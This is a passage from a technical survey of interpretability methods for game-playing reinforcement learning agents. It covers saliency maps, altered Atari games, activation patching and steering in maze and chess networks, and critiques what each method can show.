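The tests supported none of the three explanations. The researchers had picked these for being unusual, interesting or popular, so the result doesn't show how often such explanations fail. The tests also examined the saliency maps more closely than the agent's behaviour, so they may have missed, for example, an agent that aims at tunnels on one side of the screen and ignores them on the other. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses, but that experiments are needed to confirm them.

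Saliency maps have remained popular since. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on them, compared with 5 that generate altered states to explain an action. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make the maps more systematic by measuring their patterns, but this doesn't establish what the agent uses a bright region for. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody can check a saliency map of an Atari agent against the agent's true mechanism, because that mechanism is unknown. They rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and matched the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now test attribution methods on the console, whose workings are known, but they still don't know the mechanisms of the agents that play on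 it.

### Altered Atari games

Editing the game has since revealed a mistake that saliency maps had not shown. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Pong. The agents scored highly, and their saliency maps looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, the agents failed to catch the ball, even though it was still fully visible.

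An invisible opponent might confuse a network simply because the picture is unfamiliar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes another version of the game, which removes that explanation by keeping the opponent visible. Whenever the byte for the ball's horizontal speed shows that the ball is approaching the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The paddle looks normal but stands still, and the agent's performance drops again. Together, the two tests suggest that the agent had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

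Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose actions from a list of objects and the relations between them. Removing the opponent's position from those relations before training corrected the problem.

The same correlation can mislead a program that studies the game itself. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, fitted equations to the console's memory to recover the rules of Pong. The equations set the opponent's paddle speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, because the two match in most frames, but the paddle actually moves towards the ball. They propose changing the ball's speed to catch the error.

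Blüml and colleagues made more than 200 such variations, covering over 30 games, and compared agents with people on 15 of the games. About 130 volunteers practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it again, and then played an altered version that the researchers expected to be no harder. People scored higher on 13 of the altered games and lower on 2, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

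The researchers argue that when an agent performs worse on a simpler version of a game, it had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. They have specific evidence for this in Pong, but the argument is weaker elsewhere. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. A person knows that a stopped car is harmless, but an agent trained only on Freeway has never seen one. The agent might fail because it relied on a shortcut or because the input is unfamiliar, and we can't tell which from the size of the drop in performance.

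### The villager under the leaves

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. VPT learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video and was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It usually begins a game by chopping down the nearest tree.

The researchers suspected that VPT recognised trees by incidental features. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked villagers who stood under leaves, but the villagers quickly ran away. The researchers therefore replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, held it in place with four invisible blocks, and put leaves and logs above it. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes, taking about 20 punches each time.

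Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. This seems plausible, but the villager wore brown clothes, stood under leaves and could not move. Changing one of these features at a time would show which ones mattered.

VPT samples its actions, so identical starts lead to different games, and such comparisons take many episodes. In one early trial, it picked up the logs it needed for its next task and then threw them away, and the researchers had to run more than 500 further episodes to see this again. They made finer comparisons by replaying a fixed recording to the network and measuring the change in its action probabilities.

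They also gave VPT an input that no real game would produce, showing it the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row. One of its attention heads, parts of the network that select information from earlier frames, still concentrated on every fourth frame. Because the picture never changed, this pattern must come from the network itself. The researchers compare themselves to a behavioural biology laboratory with a single rat, since they studied only one trained copy of VPT. It is unknown whether another copy, trained from a different random start, would have the same pattern or attack the villager.

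### Tracing the value estimate to objects in CoinRun

Attribution can also start from a hidden layer rather than the pixels. In 2020, researchers applied this approach to an agent for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. The network has no memory and receives one small image at a time, with the player's speed drawn in a corner.

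The researchers worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Let a be that layer's activations and F(a) the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so they used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while all the activations grow together from 0 to their actual values:

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα.

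The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), which is how much the layer's activations change the value estimate. The researchers then used a standard factorisation method to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few combinations, and looked at the frames that activated each combination most. They found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

The detectors helped explain the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one, an enemy hid a buzzsaw while the player was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform the player was about to land on dropped out of view. An agent with a memory might have avoided both failures. The detectors could also be wrong. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall looked enough like a coin to raise the value estimate from 95% to 98% for a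 single step. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of error occurs.

A stronger test was to remove a detector and see what the agent could no longer do. If v is the detector's direction in channel space, multiplying the next layer's weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes that layer's response to v and leaves its response to orthogonal directions unchanged. Each network then played 10,000 levels, and the table gives the share lost to each cause.

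| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without buzzsaw detector | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without left-moving-enemy detector | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly damaged the expected ability. Collisions with right-moving enemies also increased in the last row, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

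When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the input, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. Removing the buzzsaw detector had produced only about 39% of the increase in these losses that invisibility caused. Further edits raised this to about 50% before they damaged other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The researchers also proposed a diversity hypothesis that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough at the level of detail in question. An agent can memorise a few game levels, but if it trains on many, it needs features that work in new places. To test this, they trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers rated how many features made sense. Their average ratings are shown below.

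| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They described the hypothesis as highly unproven. If it is right, DuPlessie's weak results on Ms. Pac-Man may be partly due to the game's small number of fixed mazes.

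### A neuron in LunarLander

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) combined game variables with input changes. In one of their games, LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The network receives eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and angle, so the experimenter can change one variable without drawing a picture.

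The researchers divided each variable into ranges and searched for the logical formula that best predicted when a neuron was active. They scored each formula by taking the number of states in which the neuron was active and the formula was true, and dividing it by the number in which at least one of these held. The formula "both legs are touching the ground" scored 0.984 for one neuron.

The main condition in the formula for neuron 5 was that the craft was far to the right, with a horizontal position x above 0.23. In the test state, x was 0.27, the neuron's value was 4.00, and the agent fired the left engine. When the researchers moved the craft to x = −0.24, the neuron's value fell to −4.48, which the rectifier turns into 0, and the agent fired the main engine instead.

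This confirms that neuron 5 responds to the craft's position. It doesn't confirm the boundary at 0.23, because the move also crossed the researchers' other two boundaries, at 0.12 and −0.02. A move from 0.24 to 0.22 would test that boundary alone. The result also doesn't show that neuron 5 caused the switch, because the new position reached the other neurons too, and any of them could have changed the action.

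The tests on the card game Blackjack have the same weakness. Changing the player's hand from 20 to 14 turned off a neuron that is active for high hands, and the agent took another card instead of stopping. Any competent player would do the same, so the new action is weak evidence about what the neuron does.

This inference fails in the toy agent with the unconnected spare unit, h3 = ReLU(b). With the paddle in column 1, moving the ball from column 4 to column 1 lowers h1 from 3 to 0 and h3 from 4 to 1, and the agent stays instead of moving right. Both units change with the action, but only h1 affects it.

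### How much behaviour can reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent are enough on their own to determine a world model, which is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof assumes that, for every goal made up of a sequence of at most n smaller goals, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

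The method offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and observes which one it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can succeed either by getting the door to open on at most 6 of 10 attempts, or by getting it to open on more than 6, and has to commit itself with its first action. A competent agent commits to the likelier outcome, so its choice shows roughly whether the probability is below or above 0.6. Repeating this with other numbers narrows the estimate. The error in the recovered probability is at most

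√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The result does not cover most game-playing agents. An ordinary Atari agent has one fixed reward and doesn't accept goals, so researchers can't offer it these choices. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its play, even if it plays perfectly.

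In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study how well a world model can be recovered from an agent's estimates of the return from each action. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a square d steps away has the value γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the estimates can't show which of them a move leads to. Estimates for other goals can distinguish the two squares. In a maze of four rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were predictable, but the researchers used 4 goals when they added wind and 20 when they added random teleporting. With too few goals, several world models fit the estimates equally well, and which one the method returns depends on the researcher's initial guess.

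Even a perfect world model recovered in this way isn't tied to any particular part of the network. Richens and colleagues note that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A table could list the toy agent's action for each of the 25 combinations of ball and paddle positions. It would respond to every change of input exactly as the agent does, but it would contain no unit that computes the distance between ball and paddle.

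## Evidence from changing activations

Changing the input affects all of an agent's units, so it can't show which of them produced the new action. To find out, an experimenter overwrites some of the units' activations directly. The result depends on the replacement values, and there are several reasonable ways to choose them.

### Removing a part

Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many states. Resample ablation replaces it with its value in another state chosen at random, and the experimenter averages the results over many such draws.

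These methods can give completely different results, even on the toy Catch agent. Over the 25 states, unit h1 is 0 in fifteen, 1 in four, 2 in three, 3 in two and 4 in one, so its average is 0.8. The table shows how each replacement changes the agent's action.

| Replacement for h1 | Ball right of paddle (10 states) | Ball above paddle (5 states) | Ball left of paddle (10 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
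| Zero | stay instead of right | no change | no change |
| Mean (0.8) | no change | right instead of stay | no change |
| Random draw | stay in 60% of draws | right in 40% of draws | right in 14% of draws, a tie in 12% |

Mean ablation does not change the agent's action in the ten states where zero ablation does. Instead, it makes the agent move the paddle away when it is already under the ball, because the mean of h1, 0.8, is higher than the constant score of 0.5 for staying. The value of h1 is also never 0.8 in play, since the columns are whole numbers.

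*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score text, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it takes the network outside its normal operating conditions. That is too strong for a unit like h1, which is 0 in most states. It fits a channel that is strongly negative almost everywhere better, since a zero there may itself act as a signal.

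When an ablation has no effect, the part may still be in use, because another part may do the same job.

### Copying a value from another run

In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the replacement deliberately:

1. Run the network on a base state and record an output Y.
2. Run it on a donor state, which differs in some known way, and store the activations.
3. Run the base state again, but overwrite one part with its stored value from the donor run.
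4. Compare the new output with the first two.

The usual score divides the patch's effect by the effect of replacing the whole input:

normalised effect = [Y(base with patch) − Y(base)] / [Y(donor) − Y(base)].

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the donor's. The score can also be negative or above 1, and it is useless if the two states have nearly the same output before patching.

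For the toy agent, let the base state be b = 4 and p = 1, where the agent moves right, and let the donor state be b = 0 and p = 1, where it moves left. Let Y be the score for right minus the score for left, which is 3 in the base state and −1 in the donor state.

| Copied from donor | h1 | h2 | Right | Left | Stay | Action | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | right | 0 |
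| h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | stay | 0.75 |
| h2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | right | 0.25 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | left | 1 |

Neither unit alone makes the agent move left, but the two together do. h1 alone accounts for three quarters of the change in the scores but never reproduces the donor's move, so its apparent importance depends on whether we measure scores or actions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about language models could also change with the choice of measure and the way the input was altered.

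The direction of the patch also matters. To test whether a part is needed for a behaviour, the experimenter starts from a run that shows the behaviour and copies in a value from a run that lacks it. To test whether the part is enough for the behaviour, the experimenter does the reverse. The value h1 = 3 is both needed and enough for moving right. Replacing it in the base run stops the move, and copying it into the donor run makes the paddle move right, by a score of 3 to 1. For moving left, the donor's values of h1 and h2 are both needed, but neither is enough alone.

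*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". Restoring one late neuron is enough to bring the behaviour back. But the circuit also depends on both words and an attention head, and a researcher who tested only which parts are enough to restore the behaviour would miss them.

Whether copying in an activation is enough to change the action always depends on the rest of the run. If the donor had been b = 0 and p = 4, h2 would have been 4, and copying in h1 = 3 would not have made the paddle move right.

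### A maze agent and its cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to an agent that guides a mouse through randomly generated mazes. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, takes an image of the whole maze as input, and has no memory. During training, the agent received a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

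When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separate at some square, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances in the maze. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the top right and near the square where the routes separate.

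They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. They moved the cheese around, looked at each channel, and found eleven whose activations visibly followed it. Channel 55, for example, was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere.

If these channels carry only the cheese's position, copying their values from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should have the same effect as moving the cheese when it is in a different place. The researchers tested this in 200 mazes at the square where the routes separate. The most probable action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

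The 11% may arise because the channels also carry information about something else, such as the walls, or because the unusual mixture of eleven channels from one maze and 117 from another disturbs the network.

As a control in a second test, the researchers also replaced eleven channels chosen at random from the rest. They measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends a control for any patching experiment.

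| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as predicted. But most of these channels' effect was present even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on actions in general. The average also doesn't show whether the changes were spread across many squares or concentrated at a few important ones.

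### Redirecting the mouse

The best-known experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768. The researchers chose a target square in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55, and set the activation there to +5.5 at every step. The mouse often went towards the target and ignored the real cheese, but some targets were much harder to reach than others.

Mini and colleagues measured this with a "normalised path probability" rather than by how often the mouse arrived. They multiplied the probabilities of the correct action at each of the n steps on the shortest path to the target, then took the nth root. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

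These numbers are not success rates. If the correct action had a probability of 0.647 at each of ten steps, the mouse would follow the whole path only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares near the mouse's usual route to the top right also have high values without any edit, and redirection worked less well the farther the target was from that route.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's position. Consistent with this, a longer account of the same project, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that setting channel 55 to zero reliably made the mouse less drawn to the cheese, but only slightly. A large value in the channel can often redirect the mouse, but the mouse doesn't need the channel to pursue the cheese.

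The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese when the mouse is at its starting square. Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time, while adding it did almost nothing. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent. The size of the change alone therefore doesn't explain the cheese vector's effect. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first.

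### A maze agent with several targets

A later study of Heist, another maze game, found that its agent did not have separate channels for each thing it pursued, although the eleven channels might suggest that agents do. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and replayed the same moves in the same maze with a different object at the end each time.

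No channel in the later convolutional layers appeared to specialise in one target. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. Over the course of an episode, a channel's average activations for different objects rose and fell together, with correlations averaging 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another. Sparse autoencoders didn't separate the targets either. Some channels in the first layer detected particular objects, so the network seems to combine these signals afterwards.

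Adding the same constant to every activation in a layer could change which key the agent went for first. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials without this change. When 4.8 was added to the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key first in 94% of trials, and when 5.8 was subtracted, it went for the red key first in 52%.

They think strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. These activations rose towards zero as the agent collected each object, so adding a positive constant makes the layer look as it does later in the game. This explains the switch to green, but they were unsure why a negative constant led to red.

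To test the idea, the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. In this network, zero apparently marks a region where nothing is left to do, rather than a lack of information.

It is unclear why the two agents differ. The number of targets is one possible reason, but the networks also differ in size and training, and most of the Heist results come from a single trained copy.

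### Looking ahead in chess

Patching can also test whether a network considers future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search, as AlphaZero does. They used only the network, which chooses a move from a single position. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads carry information between the squares.

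The researchers needed positions that require looking ahead, so they started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the first move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

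For each puzzle, the researchers made a donor position with one small change, such as adding or removing a piece. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the donor run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the move's probability.

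In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together.

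These results show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The selection favoured puzzles in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where they land on different squares. The squares of the opponent's reply also mattered less than the researchers expected, and they aren't sure why.

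*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found similar effects for the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit. The importance of the squares and of the head in layer 12 varied widely between sets of puzzles.

### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that it failed. They found the move Leela would choose after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. These intermediate choices made sense as chess moves, and play grew stronger in later layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but Leela finally chose a different one.

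Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. All of these tests indicated that look-ahead was working even though Leela played the wrong move.

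The correct move usually began a line that gave up material (87.3% of cases), and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move (68.3%). The researchers therefore suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrode the look-ahead. To test this, they changed the layer 13 activations by adding a direction that reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adding random directions helped much less.

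This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with the same change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. These puzzles had no intermediate solution to uncover, so the change must also improve play in some other way. We therefore can't credit all of the 71.7% to removing an override. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference, and that they ran the causal tests on only one network.

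Part of a network can affect an output without determining it. In one forgotten puzzle, a patch lowers the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, which shows that look-ahead supports the move but not that Leela will play it.

### Moving activations along a probe's direction

Researchers can also use a probe to choose the new value. The probe's weights define the direction in activation space along which its prediction increases fastest. If the network uses the same direction, moving its activations along that direction should change its output.

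Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tried this on IRIS, a network that learns to predict the next frames of an Atari game so that an agent can train on its predictions. IRIS is a model of the game rather than a policy. Linear probes could read the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, their r² was 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and above 0.99 for the paddle's.

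Zhang replaced a list of activations h in layer 5 with h + αŵ, where ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the shift, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more. In Breakout, the correlation between the size of the shift and the divergence was 0.97 for both of the ball's coordinates and for the paddle. At α = 40, shifting activations along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifting them along the ball's (0.033 against 0.002).

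Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions and relies more on the paddle. The evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.97 suggests, because a larger push in almost any direction that affects the output will change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The divergence also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. A stricter test would shift the activations by the equivalent of one column and check whether the predicted ball moves one column over.

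The ratio of 16 is also hard to interpret because the same α may correspond to a large movement of the paddle and a small movement of the ball, depending on how widely the activations normally vary in each direction. Scaling each shift to correspond to one column of movement would make the comparison fair.

Zhang also removed parts of the picture's representation in IRIS, which divides each frame into 16 regions. Zero, mean and random replacement ranked the regions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between zero and mean and above 0.99 between zero and random. The choice of ablation therefore mattered little here, although it mattered a great deal in the toy agent. The region containing the score and some of the bricks was the most important under all three methods. Removing it produced a divergence above 1, about 30 times the effect of the largest paddle shift.

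### Activations the network never produces

The main objection to all these experiments is that they may put the network into a state that never occurs in play. In the toy agent, copying only h2 from the donor gave h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, which is impossible in Catch because the ball can't be on both sides of the paddle at once.

Suppose the agent had an extra part that took the smaller of h1 and h2, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to the score for staying. The smaller number is 0 in all 25 states, so the agent would play exactly as before. But copying h2 alone would now raise the score for staying to 10.5 and stop the paddle. The experimenter might conclude that h2 normally stops the paddle, when the patch had actually activated a pathway that is never active in normal play.

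Combinations like this are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exchanging single activations between runs will eventually produce combinations outside the normal range, unless that range is a box aligned with the units. Suppose two activations normally stay within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also measure departures from the normal range in three widely used methods, including sparse autoencoders.

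Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the later layers ignore the difference, it doesn't affect claims about the output. In other cases, it can produce the result the experimenter hoped for. Grant and colleagues built a small network that gives a positive score to one class of inputs and zero to another. When they added the average difference between the classes to an input of the second class, its score became positive, which seemed to confirm that the network uses this difference. But in one of their two cases, the whole score came from a unit that was inactive for every normal input of either class.

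### The dispute over learned directions

The objection is most serious when researchers search for the direction to patch. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network that returns its input x to explain the problem. The network has three hidden units, u1 = x, u2 = 0 and u3 = x, and its output is 2 × u2 + u3. u1 does not affect the output, and u2 is "dormant", meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

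Suppose the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Copying u3 from the donor changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching the direction that combines u1 and u2 equally has the same effect. The donor's u1 is 4 higher than the base's and its u2 is the same, so the patch adds 2 to both u1 and u2. The three units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, although neither u1 nor u2 normally contributes to the output.

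Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, a language model, using sentences where it has to choose between two names. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning no preference remained. Patching a whole set of activations in layer 8 scored −8%, a slight increase in the preference. Patching only one direction within that set, trained to maximize the effect, scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that the next weights map to zero, the score fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the direction mostly worked by activating a dormant pathway.

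Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. They applied it to u3, which plainly carries the signal in the three-unit network. After they removed the part that the output weights map to zero, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so u3 would also count as an illusion under the test. In their view, such effects simply reflect how networks spread information across units.

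Their calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading combination of u1 and u2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test doesn't distinguish between the two in this small network, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it as a general criterion. It was more informative in GPT-2, where the effect of a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

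Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, address the dispute by comparing each learned direction with a patch of the entire state at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. This holds exactly in the toy Catch agent, where the scores are simple sums and the parts' effects of 0.75 and 0.25 add up to the whole effect of 1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

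They found that training often selects such parts because it rewards larger effects. In one small language model judging film reviews, a learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training goal, from maximizing the effect to matching the effect of replacing the entire input. A very large effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the network uses that direction.

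This comparison would flag the direction in GPT-2, since 46.7% is far above −8%. But it would miss the misleading direction in the three-unit network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state, so passing the comparison is necessary but not enough.

Some of the game experiments have the same weakness. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 because it redirected the mouse well, so the strength of the redirection doesn't show how much channel 55 normally matters. In Heist, most successful edits to a single position in a channel needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Copying values from real mazes, or setting Heist activations to zero, keeps activations closer to what each network normally produces.

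Games make it fairly easy to check for this problem, because an experimenter can record millions of ordinary activations and see whether the patched values, and their combinations, fall among them. Grant and colleagues also suggest looking for units that become active only after the patch. They suggest repeating the patch in other contexts too, because a change that seems harmless in one state may alter the action in another. Where possible, the experimenter can create a real game state with the desired difference and copy the whole layer's activations from it.

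### One step or every step

The maze agent has no memory, so an edit to its activations affects only the current decision. The researchers had to repeat the edit at every step to redirect the mouse. A recurrent agent carries activations forward, so a single edit can also affect later decisions. The experimenter has to choose whether to change the memory once or hold it at the new value.

Suppose a version of the toy agent has a memory m, and at each step it sets m to half its old value plus half of b − p. It scores moving right as m and staying still as 0.5. The experimenter replays a recording in which the ball is always two columns to the right, so m settles at 2. If the experimenter sets m to 0 once, the agent chooses to stay still for one step. The memory then recovers to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the agent chooses right again. If the experimenter holds m at 0, the agent chooses to stay still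 at every step.

An experimenter who changed m once and looked at the action five steps later would wrongly conclude that the memory doesn't matter. Trained agents can recover in the same way. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and on games including CoinRun and Heist, and let them repeat the same task many times without clearing their memory. The activations settled into a repeating cycle. When disturbed, the activations left the cycle briefly and then returned to it. In untrained networks, small differences grew instead.

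Other memories may not recover. If the agent saw the ball only in the first frame and stored its column, no later frame would correct a false value, so a single edit would last for the rest of the game. Real memories, such as the channels in which a Sokoban agent stores its planned path, may fall anywhere between these extremes.

Holding a value fixed prevents the network from updating that part of its memory while everything else changes, so the activations may move further outside their normal range with each step. A single edit disturbs the activations less, but researchers have to measure its effect immediately and at several later steps.

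In a live game, even a brief change to the network's activations can have lasting effects because the agent's actions change what it sees next. If the paddle misses one move, it may not reach the ball in time, even though the network's memory has fully recovered. Replaying a fixed recording to the network separates effects that persist in memory from those caused by different observations, since the observations stay the same whatever action the agent chooses.

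## Evidence from the weights

An experiment on activations measures the effect of one change in one state. The weights are the same in every state, so a fact learned from them can hold for all states. Reading the weights doesn't require running the network, but it gets harder with every layer. The weights alone also don't show which parts of the network the agent uses during play.

### Multiplying weights together

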